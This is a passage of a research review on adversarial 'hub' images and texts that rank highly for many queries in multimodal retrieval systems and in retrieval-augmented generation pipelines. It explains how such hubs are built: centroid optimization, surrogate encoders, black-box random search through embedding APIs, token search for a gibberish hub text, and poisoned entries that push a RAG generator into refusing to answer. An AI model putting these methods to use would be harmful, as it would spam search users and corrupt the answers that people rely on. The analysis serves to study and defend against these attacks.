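|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 62.8% | 10.7 | 96.4% |
| 16/255 | 85.1% | 3.1 | 99.0% |
| 32/255 | 90.5% | 1.4 | 99.4% |
| 64/255 | 91.5% | 1.1 | 99.5% |

Doubling the bound from 8/255 to 16/255 adds 22 points at k = 1, and doubling it twice more adds only six. A tight bound mostly keeps the hub from ranking first, since even at 8/255 the hub is in the top ten for 96% of captions. The starting picture also matters more at 8/255, where results vary much more from hub to hub.

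Freiberger and colleagues report "poor results" for projected gradient descent when it was restricted to small changes, with limits of 10 or less. They take this as a sign that a hub's embedding has to lie far from those of natural images. Shereen and colleagues, however, found that a limit of 8/255 was enough for near-perfect results on a large CLIP model of the same design. Their images ranked first for 90% to 98% of test questions on one collection of 1,000 document pages, though each figure is based on only 20 questions and five starting images.

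The difference probably comes from what each hub had to outscore. CLIP is bad at finding document pages, and before the attack it ranked the right page first for only 21% of the questions. Freiberger and colleagues wanted one image to outscore nearly every photograph of the objects named in the captions, even for the hardest caption. The smallest change that makes a hub therefore depends on the encoder, the objective and how highly the ordinary results score.

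The images that Shereen and colleagues built on the same collection never ranked first with two newer encoders, ColPali and GME. The researchers suggest that the modality gap explains this. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, CLIP's questions and pages form separate groups while those of the newer encoders mix, which would leave no single region close to all the questions. But such a map is weak evidence about distances in the original high-dimensional space. Even when the researchers targeted a single question, the altered page ranked first in only two to four of five runs with these encoders, so the bound on the alteration or stronger competition from other pages must account for some of the failure.

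ColPali represents each question and page with many vectors, so an attacker also has no single embedding to move. For each question vector, it finds the best match on the page, then adds up the scores. When Shereen and colleagues replaced the best match with an average over the page, the hit rate at k = 1 rose from zero to 25%.

### Which centre to aim at

The geometric median and the trimmed centroid do about as well as the centroid because they are also averages. The geometric median weights each query in inverse proportion to its distance from the median. The captions probably all lie at a similar distance from their centre, as points in high-dimensional data tend to, so the weights are nearly equal and the median is close to the centroid. The trimmed centroid leaves out the most distant queries, which changes the result little, so outlying captions evidently do little harm in MS COCO.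 The three methods might perform differently on a messier set of queries.

The medoid does much worse because it is a real query, so much of what a hub aimed at it matches is specific to one scene. Even so, the medoid hubs that Zhang and colleagues built reached the top ten for 29.2% of captions, with a median rank of 44. They ranked first for 11.8% of captions, or roughly 2,950, about 29 times as many as the strongest natural hub.

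### Recognizable pictures and pure disruption

The pixel bound matters most to an attacker who wants people to see a message, such as an advert or a piece of misinformation. Zhang and colleagues call an image that still carries such a message a "rational" hub. They use "reckless" for a hub that has no meaning for a viewer and only makes the search results worse. They concentrate on rational hubs and note that an attacker who wants only disruption can drop the bound.

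With ImageBind, removing the perturbation limit would make the hub rank first for few additional queries, judging by how little the hit rate rises between limits of 32/255 and 64/255. Removing it may help more where the ordinary results score higher. In the painting test, the hub made without a limit scored about 0.54 for every title, while the one made with a limit of 15 scored between 0.45 and 0.49.

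An unrecognizable image is easy to spot if someone looks at it, but Freiberger and colleagues point out that search engines collect pictures from the web and that many sites accept uploads through a form, often with no human check. Such an image can therefore push relevant results down the rankings before anyone sees it.

For recognizable hubs, there is much less evidence that people would not notice the changes than there is for the hit rates. Zhang and colleagues describe 16/255 as a good balance between success and "imperceptibility", but they did not ask anyone to look at the images. They rely on the bound itself, which is common in other work on adversarial images. The bound limits the change in each colour value to 16 levels but does not control the pattern the changes make together, and the same pattern is likely to show more on a plain white page than on a photograph of leaves.

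Freiberger and colleagues used almost the same limit and say their images have visible artefacts, which they think an attentive person might spot but a distracted one might miss. They invite readers to judge from the printed examples. Shereen and colleagues, going by their own impression of the examples they show, call their altered pages "almost indistinguishable" from the originals at 8/255.

A hub image can still work as an advert if its alterations are visible, as long as people recognize the product. The printed examples make it plausible that they would, but none of these papers tested whether viewers would notice anything odd.

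## How many queries one hub captures

The 85.1% hit rate for ImageBind comes from a test that Zhang and colleagues repeated with three other encoders. For each encoder, they built 100 hubs, added them one at a time to the gallery of 5,000 MS COCO photographs, and ran all 25,000 captions as queries. The attacker has a copy of the encoder and 100 of the captions. Those 100 are too few to affect the hit rate much, even if the hub ranks first for all of them.

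### Text queries and photographs

Two of the encoders come from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. The ViT model processes an image as a grid of patches, while RN50 uses an older convolutional design. The table gives the average hit rate of the 100 hubs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Encoder | Correct photograph first, before the attack | Hub hit rate at k = 1 | Hub hit rate at k = 10 |
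|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 85.1% ± 3.1 | 99.0% ± 0.4 |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 48.5% | 84.4% ± 3.5 | 98.9% ± 0.5 |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 28.3% | 97.6% ± 1.6 | 99.7% ± 0.3 |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 62.0% ± 18.7 | 87.5% ± 10.4 |

The first two rows are nearly identical, probably because ImageBind kept OpenCLIP-ViT's image encoder and added other kinds of data to it. The table is therefore closer to three independent tests than four.

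A less accurate encoder is not always easier to attack. RN50 finds the correct photograph less often than the ViT model, and its hubs capture more queries, as one would expect if the correct photographs are easier to outscore. But AudioCLIP is the least accurate of the four, and its hubs capture the fewest queries and vary far more in how many they capture. An attacker who has the encoder could build several hubs, test them on sample captions and keep the best, so the average of 62.0% probably understates the risk.

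Natural hubs capture far fewer queries than adversarial ones. In Zhang and colleagues' count for ImageBind, the adversarial hub ranked first for 21,136 captions and the strongest natural hub for 102, a ratio of 207 to 1. With the adversarial hub present, the 5,000 ordinary photographs together ranked first for 3,864 captions, an average of less than one each instead of the usual five.

### Sound clips and bird photographs

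Hubs also work for sound. Zhang and colleagues altered sound clips from AudioCaps, a collection of captioned recordings, to make hubs, then searched a gallery of 816 clips using their captions. The hubs ranked first for 52.2% of captions with ImageBind and 58.0% with AudioCLIP, and reached the top ten for 81.3% and 85.8%, respectively.

With ImageBind, the rate for audio is well below the rate for photographs, even though the gallery was a sixth of the size and the correct clip ranked first for only 10.6% of captions before the attack. A sound's embedding may be harder to move to the target within the permitted change. But the limits on pixels and on audio values are not comparable, so the test doesn't show whether sound is harder to attack in general.

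For image-to-image search, Zhang and colleagues used CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The gallery held one photograph of each species, and another 5,724 photographs served as queries.

| Encoder | Hub hit rate at k = 1 | At k = 5 | At k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 5.5% | 62.2% | 87.7% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 4.1% | 61.0% | 90.7% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 20.0% | 59.4% | 77.7% |
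| AudioCLIP | 13.3% | 44.8% | 66.7% |

The figures at k = 1 are a better guide than those at k = 10, which are almost as bad as the figures for captions. Ten results are 5% of this gallery, compared with 0.2% of the MS COCO gallery, so the hub can reach the top ten more easily here. With ImageBind, the hub's median rank was about 4, so about three birds typically ranked above it. In a gallery ten times larger with the same mix of birds, about 30 would rank above it, and the hub would usually miss the top ten. The figures at k = 1 are low because ordinary photographs match each other much more closely than they match captions.

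The advantage over natural hubs is also much smaller here. With OpenCLIP-ViT, the adversarial hub ranked first for only 1.9 times as many queries as the strongest natural hub. Zhang and colleagues add that some of a natural hub's first places are correct, since each species has about 28 query photographs, while an adversarial hub is irrelevant "by construction". That isn't quite right for their own test, because each adversarial hub began as a gallery photograph and should still show the right species for about 28 queries.

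### A text that matches almost any photograph

Hubs can also be built in the opposite direction, with images as queries and texts in the gallery. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) looked for a single text that scores highly with as many photographs as possible. Such a text could disrupt caption search and fool CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well a caption fits an image. CLIPScore multiplies the cosine similarity of the two embeddings by 2.5 and sets negative values to zero.

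The target is again an average embedding, this time of 5,000 MS COCO validation images. It is harder to reach because text is made of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), which an attacker can't adjust in small steps toward the target as they can pixels. Deguchi and colleagues dealt with this in two stages.

They first trained a language model to turn text embeddings back into captions. They gave it the target embedding, generated 4,096 candidate texts and kept the one with the highest average score. They then improved this text by choosing a position at random, trying every token in the vocabulary there and keeping the best few versions. They repeated this until no single replacement helped. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model, the search made 382 replacements in a 23-token text and took about three and a half hours on eight GPUs. The search needs only the encoder's embeddings, not its weights.

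The resulting text begins with "today color photo" and continues as gibberish. Deguchi and colleagues compared it with human captions on the 5,000 MS COCO test images. They also added it to the caption gallery and used the images as queries. The table shows six of the eleven encoders they tested.

| Encoder | CLIPScore of human captions | CLIPScore of hub text | Images for which hub text outscores the human caption | Correct caption first, before | Correct caption first, after |
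|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.759 | 0.842 | 78.6% | 50.5% | 44.2% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 0.654 | 0.701 | 67.7% | 57.0% | 52.4% |
| LAION ViT-g/14 | 0.721 | 0.747 | 58.2% | 64.7% | 59.7% |
| Apple DFN5B ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 0.837 | 1.023 | 90.0% | 70.4% | 41.1% |
| BAAI AltCLIP | 0.635 | 0.643 | 52.1% | 57.9% | 50.4% |
| Google SigLIP 2 | 0.381 | 0.406 | not reported | 69.4% | 54.2% |

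On MS COCO, the hub text scored higher on average than the human captions with all eleven encoders. On nocaps, a collection of 4,500 captioned photographs, it did so with only SigLIP 2 and five of the ten CLIP-style encoders. The most accurate encoder in the table, Apple's, was also the most vulnerable on MS COCO, so a more accurate encoder is not necessarily more resistant to hubs.

Outscoring a human caption is much easier than ranking first, which requires outscoring every caption in the gallery, including all five correct ones. With ViT-B/32, the hub text outscored the human caption for 78.6% of images but displaced a correct caption from first place for only 6.3%. With Apple's encoder, it displaced a correct caption from first place for 29.3%. These displacement rates are lower bounds on the full hit rates, since the hub text can also displace wrong captions that ranked first. Deguchi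 and colleagues don't report the full hit rates, but the last column of the table gives upper limits. With Apple's encoder, a correct caption still ranked first for 41.1% of images, so the hub text ranked first for at most 58.9%. The limit is lower for the other five encoders. A single hub text therefore appears to capture fewer queries than a single hub image, although the encoders and galleries differ.

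In a less direct test, they added 1,000 copies of the hub text to the gallery and checked whether the correct captions stayed in the top 1,000 results. A correct caption that scores below the hub text drops out because all the copies rank above it. With ViT-B/32, 52.2% of the correct captions stayed in, which implies that the hub text outscored about 48% of them. When they added 1,000 copies of a random caption instead, 98.6% stayed in. The 48% is hard to reconcile with the 78.6% from the captioning test, which used the same encoder and collection. The two tests may have prepared the images or the text differently. On either figure, a meaningless string scores higher than a large share of accurate captions.

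The reverse attack also helps to explain the modality gap. Deguchi and colleagues plotted the embeddings in three dimensions and found that, as the search changed the text, its embedding left the region where captions lie and moved towards the middle of the images. A three-dimensional plot represents a space with hundreds of dimensions only crudely, but the text's high scores also support this result. The gap evidently describes where ordinary texts and images land and does not limit where an encoder can put unusual ones, so an attacker can cross it with either a text or an image.

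An attacker who wants the item to look normal still does better with an image, because the search for a hub text replaces the original wording.

### What happens in a larger gallery

The hit rates above for hub images all come from galleries of at most 5,000 items, far fewer than a shopping site or a web search engine holds. Adding ordinary images to a gallery can never improve a hub's rank and can make it much worse. Suppose that for some caption, one ordinary photograph in 10,000 scores higher than the hub. The hub then has a 61% chance of ranking first in a random gallery of 5,000 photographs, but in a gallery of a million, about 100 photographs would rank above it.

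A hub's rank grows roughly in proportion to the size of the gallery, as long as the new images resemble the old ones. A hit rate of 85% at k = 1 among 5,000 photographs therefore corresponds to roughly 85% at k = 10 among 50,000, or at k = 200 among a million. This probably underestimates the hub's success a little, because the photograph that outranks the hub is often the correct one, and a larger gallery need not contain more copies of it. With ImageBind, the hub failed to come first for 14.9% of captions, and the correct photograph came first for most of these (10.9% of all captions).

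A rough calculation suggests that the hub would keep most of its first places in a gallery of 50,000 photographs and lose perhaps half of them in a gallery of a million. With ImageBind, a random photograph scores 0.014 with a caption on average. The best wrong photograph among 5,000 probably scores about 0.31, since it beats the correct one about half the time. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 50,000 would score about 0.36 and the best of a million about 0.41. The hub's average score, 0.392, falls between these two. The estimate is uncertain because real scores may not follow a bell curve so far from the average.

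Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, where they added a single altered screenshot to about 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages. They attacked ColPali and DSE, two retrievers built on vision-language models (language models that also take images as input). DSE, unlike ColPali, gives each page a single embedding.

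Zhuang and colleagues optimized each screenshot against about 30,000 training questions, then tested it on 3,610 others from the same source. They did this for 100 starting pages, chosen from those least relevant to the test questions.

| Retriever | Hub hit rate at k = 1 | At k = 10 | At k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | 11.8% | 41.9% | 70.0% |
| ColPali | 10.3% | 26.4% | 52.0% |

These hubs ranked first far less often than those in the MS COCO test, but the larger gallery could account for much of the difference. A hub that ranks 100th in the full collection has 99 pages above it. A random sample of 5,000 pages would include, on average, fewer than 0.5 of those 99, so the hub would often rank first in the sample.

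Even in such a large gallery, an altered page can easily reach the top for a narrow set of questions. When Zhuang and colleagues optimized a screenshot for ten similar questions and tested it on the same ten, it ranked first every time with both retrievers. Covering thousands of different questions with one page is harder.

The changes in this test were also much more visible than those in the MS COCO test. The results in the table come from an attack that could change each of the page's pixels by any amount, and when Zhuang and colleagues limited the changes, the attack worked poorly on unseen questions. Another of their methods keeps the original page readable by shrinking it slightly and putting all the noise in a border around it. With DSE, the altered page ranked in the top ten for 40.0% of questions, almost as many as with the unrestricted attack, but with ColPali it did so for only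 9.9%.

A collection of 1.2 million Wikipedia screenshots is small compared with the web, and screenshots of pages differ from photographs. No published test appears to measure a hub image in a gallery of a million ordinary photographs, let alone in one of billions of images. Based on the results so far, one hub could probably reach the top 100 for many queries in a gallery of a million images, but it might rank first for only a small share of them.

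### Newer encoders

The highest hit rates come from fairly old encoders: CLIP (2021), AudioCLIP (2022) and ImageBind (2023). The evidence on later encoders is thinner and partly contradictory.

Shereen and colleagues tried to make single pages that match every question. With ColPali and GME, another retriever built on a vision-language model, these pages never ranked first. They reached the top five for 5% to 6% of questions with ColPali and 13% to 19% with GME, in a gallery of only 1,000 pages. Some pages aimed at a single question did rank first. Yet the screenshots that Zhuang and colleagues built ranked first for 10.3% of questions with a slightly earlier version of ColPali, in a gallery about 1,200 times larger.

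Differences in attack strength probably explain most of this. Shereen and colleagues limited each pixel change to 8/255, ran 250 steps and optimized against about 80 questions, and their image also had to make the system give a chosen reply. Zhuang and colleagues had no such limit, ran 3,000 steps, used hundreds of times as many questions and aimed only at retrieval. The questions and competing pages differed too. The zero hit rate therefore shows only that ColPali resists a weak attack aimed at every question, not that retrievers of this kind are immune.

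On SigLIP 2, which Google released in 2025, the hub text took first place from a correct caption for 15.2% of images, more than with any encoder in the table except Apple's. SigLIP 2 is trained with a different loss function from CLIP's, so this result suggests that hubs do not depend on CLIP's training method. No published test appears to have tried a hub image on SigLIP 2, or on any retrieval encoder released in 2026. A hub image would plausibly work on SigLIP 2 too, since pixels are easier to optimize than words, but the hub text result gives no basis for estimating the hit rate.

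## When the encoder or the users' queries are unknown

The highest hit rates come from tests where the attacker has a copy of the encoder and a sample of captions from the same source as the test queries. Zhang and colleagues justify giving the attacker the encoder by arguing that many systems use public ones such as CLIP, that weights can leak, and that a system's security should not depend on secrecy. They also tested attackers who lack the encoder or have the wrong queries.

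### Hubs built on other encoders

An attacker who does not have the target encoder can build a hub on public encoders, called surrogates, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Using several surrogates at once should help, because a change to the image that works on all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one.

Zhang and colleagues run the same sample captions through the text encoder of each surrogate. Each surrogate then has its own centroid, since embeddings from different encoders are not comparable. With K surrogates, they look for a single change δ to the picture x, within the usual pixel bound, that maximizes

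(1/K) Σ cos(Fᵢ(x + δ), cᵢ),

where Fᵢ is the image encoder of surrogate i and cᵢ is its centroid. They tested the resulting hubs on MS COCO.

| Target encoder | Hub hit rate at k = 1 | At k = 10 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9% | 98.2% | 1 |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 76.2% | 98.1% | 1 |
| AudioCLIP | 0.2% | 1.1% | 597 |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 764 |

The two high figures are weak evidence of transfer between different encoders, because ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT almost certainly use the same encoders for text and images. In *ImageBind*, Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) froze pretrained image and text encoders from OpenCLIP and trained only the encoders for sound, depth, heat and motion. ImageBind's scores on image and text tasks therefore match OpenCLIP's.

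An earlier version of the hub paper has even clearer evidence. Zhang and colleagues built hubs using only OpenCLIP-ViT and tested them on ImageBind, where they ranked first for 87.8% of captions, compared with 87.7% for hubs built on ImageBind itself. An attacker with access to OpenCLIP-ViT can therefore attack ImageBind about as well as one with access to ImageBind.

The 76% hit rate is only about eight points below that of hubs built on the target itself, so it may still be useful to an attacker who can guess the encoder but isn't sure. If the surrogates included unrelated encoders as well as the target's twin, which would explain the drop, then one image can work against several candidate encoders, and the attacker would not need to know which public encoder a site uses as long as it was among the surrogates.

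The other two rows are the real test of transfer, and the attack nearly fails in both. Hit rates of 0.2% and 0.1% correspond to about 50 and 25 captions, while the strongest natural hub with ImageBind captured 102, so these hubs are no more harmful than natural ones. The attack does transfer partially, since the hubs' median ranks are much better than chance. The hubs have moved closer to the captions in the target's space, but rarely far enough to outscore the best photograph for a caption.

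Shared weights seem to explain this pattern better than similar architectures do. In the earlier version, Zhang and colleagues link it to previous findings that adversarial inputs transfer between similar architectures but not between different ones. But AudioCLIP is a fine-tuned CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, the same architecture as OpenCLIP-RN50, and hubs built on OpenCLIP-RN50 ranked first for only 0.3% of captions with AudioCLIP. Zhang and colleagues also point out that ImageBind leaves its CLIP model unchanged, while AudioCLIP alters its own.

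The test includes no pair of ViT encoders that different groups trained separately. This omission would matter for many real systems, since an attacker might well have one such encoder when a site uses another. The method was also not designed mainly for transfer, so a better one might transfer more successfully.

*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) describes how to alter an image or sound so that its embedding lands close to that of a chosen input of another kind, such as a sentence. A version of the attack that does not need the encoder's weights worked on Titan, Amazon's proprietary encoder. Making a hub is the same kind of alignment, with the centroid of the queries' embeddings as the target, so this result makes hubs on a secret encoder more plausible. But a hub must also outscore the best ordinary image for thousands of queries, which the Titan experiment did not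 test.

### Hubs refined from the encoder's output

Some companies sell access to an encoder without releasing it. Customers send a text or picture and receive its embedding. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Google's Vertex AI, which the furniture retailer Wayfair uses for embeddings. An attacker can sign up for the same service.

The attacker first submits the sample queries and averages their embeddings to get the centroid. They then change the image at random, submit it, and keep the change if the new embedding is closer to the centroid. Zhang and colleagues adapted a random search of this kind, called Square Attack, and allowed it 100,000 requests for each hub. The table gives the averages with their standard deviations.

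| Target encoder | Hub hit rate at k = 1 | At k = 10 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 5.0% ± 3.9 | 23.4% ± 9.9 | 42 |
| AudioCLIP | 4.6% ± 3.7 | 22.9% ± 11.5 | 61 |
| ImageBind | 0.7% ± 1.1 | 15.2% ± 16.1 | 121 |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 0.7% ± 1.1 | 15.7% ± 16.3 | 115 |

This method works much better on the two encoders where transfer failed. With OpenCLIP-RN50, the average hub ranked first for about 1,250 captions, compared with about 25 for the transferred hubs. Even 0.7% of the captions is 175, more than the strongest natural hub captured with ImageBind.

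Individual hubs also vary widely around these averages. With ImageBind, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so a few hubs must do far better than the rest. An attacker can identify the promising ones without seeing the gallery by measuring how close each finished hub's returned embedding is to the centroid.

Random search is still much weaker than having the encoder's weights, because a random trial shows only whether one change helped, while a gradient shows which way to change every pixel. More requests would presumably produce better hubs. The evolutionary search by Freiberger and colleagues scored more than five times as many images for each hub, although its hubs did not have to stay close to a given image. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, which could mean refining a transferred hub on the target, but leave this to future work.

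The attack works only if the system returns embeddings, or at least exact similarity scores. Someone who can only use a site's search box sees which images came up and in what order, which is much less information. They would also have to upload each trial image before seeing where it ranked.

### The Pinecone sample application

Zhang and colleagues also tested hubs on an image-to-image search application from Pinecone, a company whose vector database stores embeddings and finds the ones nearest to a query. The gallery held the same 200 bird photographs as in their other image-to-image tests. The hubs ranked first for 7.5% of queries, in the top three for 21.4% and in the top five for 31.7%. An image ranked at random would reach those positions for about 0.5%, 1.5% and 2.5% of queries.

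They call this comparable to the results with known encoders. That is fair at k = 1, where the known-encoder hubs reached between 4.1% and 20.0%, but not at k = 5, where even the weakest reached 44.8%. The attack did little damage to the results, with the right species ranking first for 25.4% of queries before it and 24.5% after.

The paper describes the application's encoder as a proprietary variant of CLIP, but the published code uses a public one. The code in Pinecone's *Image search* (2023), a tutorial for programmers, loads Hugging Face's *clip-vit-base-patch32*, which is OpenAI's public model converted to run in JavaScript. Unless Zhang and colleagues used a different version of the application, an attacker could have read the code, downloaded the same encoder and built the hub on it directly.

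The result therefore provides little evidence about encoders that are really secret, but it does show that hubs can work in an application the researchers did not write. It does not expose a fault in the database. In Pinecone's tutorial, the user's own server computes the embeddings, and the database only stores them and returns the six nearest, so any vector database that worked correctly would return the hub too.

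Pinecone's *Multimodal search*, another sample application, would be a harder test. It uses Google's hosted encoder to find outfits from a text, image or video query.

### Hubs built from the wrong queries

An attacker may have the encoder but no record of users' queries. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by building hubs from the texts of other collections and testing them on the MS COCO captions. These collections were MSR-VTT, which describes short video clips; AudioCaps, which describes sound recordings; and CUB-200, whose texts are all about birds.

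| Source of the sample queries | Hub hit rate at k = 1 | At k = 10 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT | 35.8% | 76.8% | 2.7 |
| AudioCaps | 10.6% | 41.9% | 17 |
| CUB-200 | 4.8% | 23.0% | 42 |

With MS COCO captions as the sample, the hit rate at k = 1 was 85.1%, so even in the best case the attacker lost more than half of the first places by using the wrong queries. The loss is steep because a substitute sample has a different centroid. If the substitute and real centroids are separated by an angle φ, and the hub's own error is unrelated to the difference between them, an ImageBind hub's average similarity to the captions falls from 0.392 to about 0.392 × cos φ. The hub loses its advantage when φ is a little under 40 degrees, where its average similarity is 0.311, the same as for matching photographs.

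The size of that angle depends on how much the two sets of texts have in common. Descriptions of video clips have much in common with descriptions of photographs, because both are mostly sentences about people, objects and scenes. Descriptions of sounds mention many of the same things, such as dogs and cars, but they also all emphasize noise, which photo captions don't. Texts about birds all share a subject that is irrelevant to most MS COCO captions. The hub also matches that subject, which makes it less similar to everything else.

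This would make the bird hub similar to one aimed at a single caption. Consistent with this, hubs aimed at the most central MS COCO caption had a similar median rank, 44. But the three collections differ in both subject and style, so the test cannot separate their effects. Zhang and colleagues mention both, noting that MSR-VTT is visually similar to MS COCO and that CUB-200 focuses on fine distinctions between categories rather than general description.

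Even the bird hubs ranked first for about 1,200 captions, roughly twelve times as many as the strongest natural hub. The MSR-VTT hubs appeared in the top 10 results for more than three quarters of the captions, which may be enough for an attacker who wants an image on the first page of a shop's results.

### How search queries differ from captions

All of these tests use captions as queries. The people who wrote the MS COCO captions described a photograph they were looking at, in a full sentence. People searching for an image haven't seen it and often type only a few words. Vespa's *Use Case*, a sample text-to-image search application built on CLIP, uses "two people bicycling" as its example query. Queries on a real site may also include brand names, misspellings and several languages, and some will be far more common than others.

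Short queries alone are unlikely to stop hubs, since those built by Freiberger and colleagues worked on ImageNet labels, which are typically only a word or two. The location of the queries' centre matters more, and an attacker can correct for that with a better sample. Zhang and colleagues suggest that example queries from a public demonstration could help. In text search, Li and colleagues found that public queries were a good substitute on some collections but a poorer one on MS MARCO.

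A better sample cannot help if the queries have little in common. If random pairs of queries had an average similarity of 0.04, no image could have an average similarity to them above 0.20, well below what a matching photograph scores in ImageBind. Queries might be more varied than the MS COCO captions on a general marketplace and less varied at a shop that sells only shoes.

Ordinary images may also be harder to outrank on a real site. Each MS COCO caption has one correct photograph in the gallery, but a query such as "running shoes" might have thousands of good matches in a shop's catalogue. The best of these will usually score higher than a single correct photograph would, so a hub would need a higher similarity to the query to rank first.

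## Spam, denial of service and hubs aimed at one subject

Zhang and colleagues describe planting a hub image either as spam, to get people to see it, or as denial of service, to keep them from finding anything else. A hub fills only one place in each list of results, so it suits spam much better than denial of service.

### What one hub does to the correct results

In their MS COCO tests, Zhang and colleagues also measured recall of the correct photographs before and after adding one hub to the gallery of 5,000. The table shows the results.

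| Encoder | Recall at 1 | Recall at 5 | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% → 10.9% | 72.7% → 69.6% | 81.0% → 79.8% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 48.5% → 11.3% | 72.8% → 69.8% | 81.1% → 79.9% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 28.3% → 1.4% | 53.0% → 49.8% | 64.1% → 62.2% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% → 8.8% | 39.5% → 36.9% | 50.7% → 49.3% |

Adding one item to a gallery can push a correct photograph down by at most one place. The photograph therefore drops out of the top ten only if it was tenth and the hub ranks above it. With ImageBind, this happened for 1.2% of captions, or about 300. The hub displaced the correct photograph from first place (k = 1) for 37.5% of captions, or about 9,400. Those photographs moved to second place, where anyone looking at a page of results would still see them.

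The hub's hit rate slightly overstates this damage. The ImageBind hub ranked first for 85.1% of all captions, but for 77% of the captions whose correct photograph had previously ranked first. The other three encoders show the same pattern. A correct photograph that already ranks first tends to have a high score, so it is harder to displace than a wrong one.

The figures for sound are less reliable. With ImageBind, recall at 1 on AudioCaps fell only from 10.6% to 7.3%, since the correct clip seldom ranked first anyway. But the median rank of the correct clip went from 13 to 16, and adding one item can move the median by at most one place, so something else must have differed between the two measurements.

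An attacker needs more hubs to push every genuine image out of a longer list of results. If h hubs rank above every genuine image, recall at k falls to what recall at k − h was before the attack. With ImageBind, five such hubs would cut recall at 10 from 81.0% to 72.7%, nine would cut it to 48.4%, and ten would cut it to zero.

Real hubs would reduce recall a little less, because they don't outrank the correct photograph for every caption. With one hub in place, the correct photograph still ranked first for 10.9% of captions. Nine more hubs could push it no lower than tenth for those captions, so ten hubs of this strength would leave recall at 10 of at least about 11%. Zhang and colleagues tested hubs only one at a time, but they say an attacker could easily plant several.

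Spam can work without displacing the correct results, since an advert in fourth place is still on the page. On the bird photographs, the ImageBind hub seldom ranked first, and recall of the correct species barely changed, from 59.2% to 55.7% at k = 1 and from 92.3% to 91.0% at k = 10. The attack therefore failed as denial of service, but the hub was among the top ten results for 87.7% of queries, which might be enough for an advertiser.

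For spam, the useful measure is the hub's hit rate among the results people actually see, though this doesn't show whether anyone clicks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hubs could promote products in online shops, songs on streaming services and misinformation on social media, but they measured hubs' positions in result lists, not how people responded to them.

### When a language model reads the results

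A person searching for a bus can skip a shoe advert. This is harder for a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using items that a retriever has found. Such a system may pass only one or two images to the model, so one hub can make up half or all of what the model receives. Denial of service can also mean making the system refuse to answer, for example with "I don't know", as Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) define it in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

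Ha and colleagues tested something close to a universal hub in this setting and called it a globalized poisoning attack. In their system, a CLIP model finds the N images most similar to a text question. In some tests, a vision-language model (the reranker) then estimates the probability that each image is relevant to the question, and the system keeps the K images with the highest probability. A vision-language model (the generator) also writes the answer.

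They took questions from MultimodalQA, where each question goes with one image, and WebQA, where many questions need two. To make sure retrieval mattered, they kept only questions that two models had both answered wrongly without it. This left 125 from MultimodalQA and 1,261 from WebQA. The questions' images make up the searchable collections, so the one for MultimodalQA presumably holds only a few hundred images.

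The attack starts from random noise and maximizes the sum of the image's similarities to all the questions in the task, which amounts to aiming at their centroid. Unlike Zhang and colleagues with their hubs, Ha and colleagues optimized the image on the same questions they used to test it, so *MM-PoisonRAG* doesn't show how well the image would do on questions the attacker had never seen. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise criticizes most attacks on multimodal RAG for assuming that the attacker knows users' future queries.

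The attack has two versions. In the first, the attacker has access only to the retriever and plants five entries, each with a caption claiming that the image is always relevant. In the second, the attacker has the weights of the retriever, reranker and generator, but plants only one entry. This version adds two terms to the objective above, one for the probability that the reranker accepts the image and one for the probability that the generator answers "sorry".

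The table gives results with the model LLaVA as both reranker and generator. "Recall" is the share of the right images that reached the generator. The generator received one image per question for MultimodalQA and two for WebQA. The reranker chose from five images and did not use captions in these tests.

| Setting | MultimodalQA recall | MultimodalQA accuracy | WebQA recall | WebQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
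| No reranker, no attack | 83.2% | 59.2% | 60.3% | 26.0% |
| No reranker, five entries | 1.6% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 13.4% |
| No reranker, one entry | 5.6% | 9.6% | 44.9% | 0.4% |
| Reranker, no attack | 66.4% | 51.2% | 58.2% | 25.0% |
| Reranker, five entries | 1.6% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 12.7% |
| Reranker, one entry | 30.4% | 23.2% | 41.7% | 0.6% |

Much of this result comes from the number of images planted. The reranker chose from five images and the attacker planted five, so for nearly every question the reranker had only hubs to choose from. Ha and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs very little access to do the most damage. This attacker did need little access, but also planted five times as many entries. If the system had retrieved six or more images, the reranker would have had at least one genuine image to choose from, and the result might have been quite different.

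The retriever returns one result per query on MultimodalQA and two on WebQA, so a single entry can take up all of the results on MultimodalQA but only half on WebQA. Recall therefore fell almost to zero on MultimodalQA and by about a quarter on WebQA.

On WebQA, answer accuracy did not fall in proportion to the number of right images lost. With five entries, none of the right images reached the generator, yet it kept half of its accuracy, probably through guesses that happened to contain the right key terms. With one entry, three quarters of the right images still reached it, but accuracy fell almost to zero. A generator reads its images together, so one bad image can spoil the whole answer, whereas one bad result on a search page of ten still leaves nine good ones.

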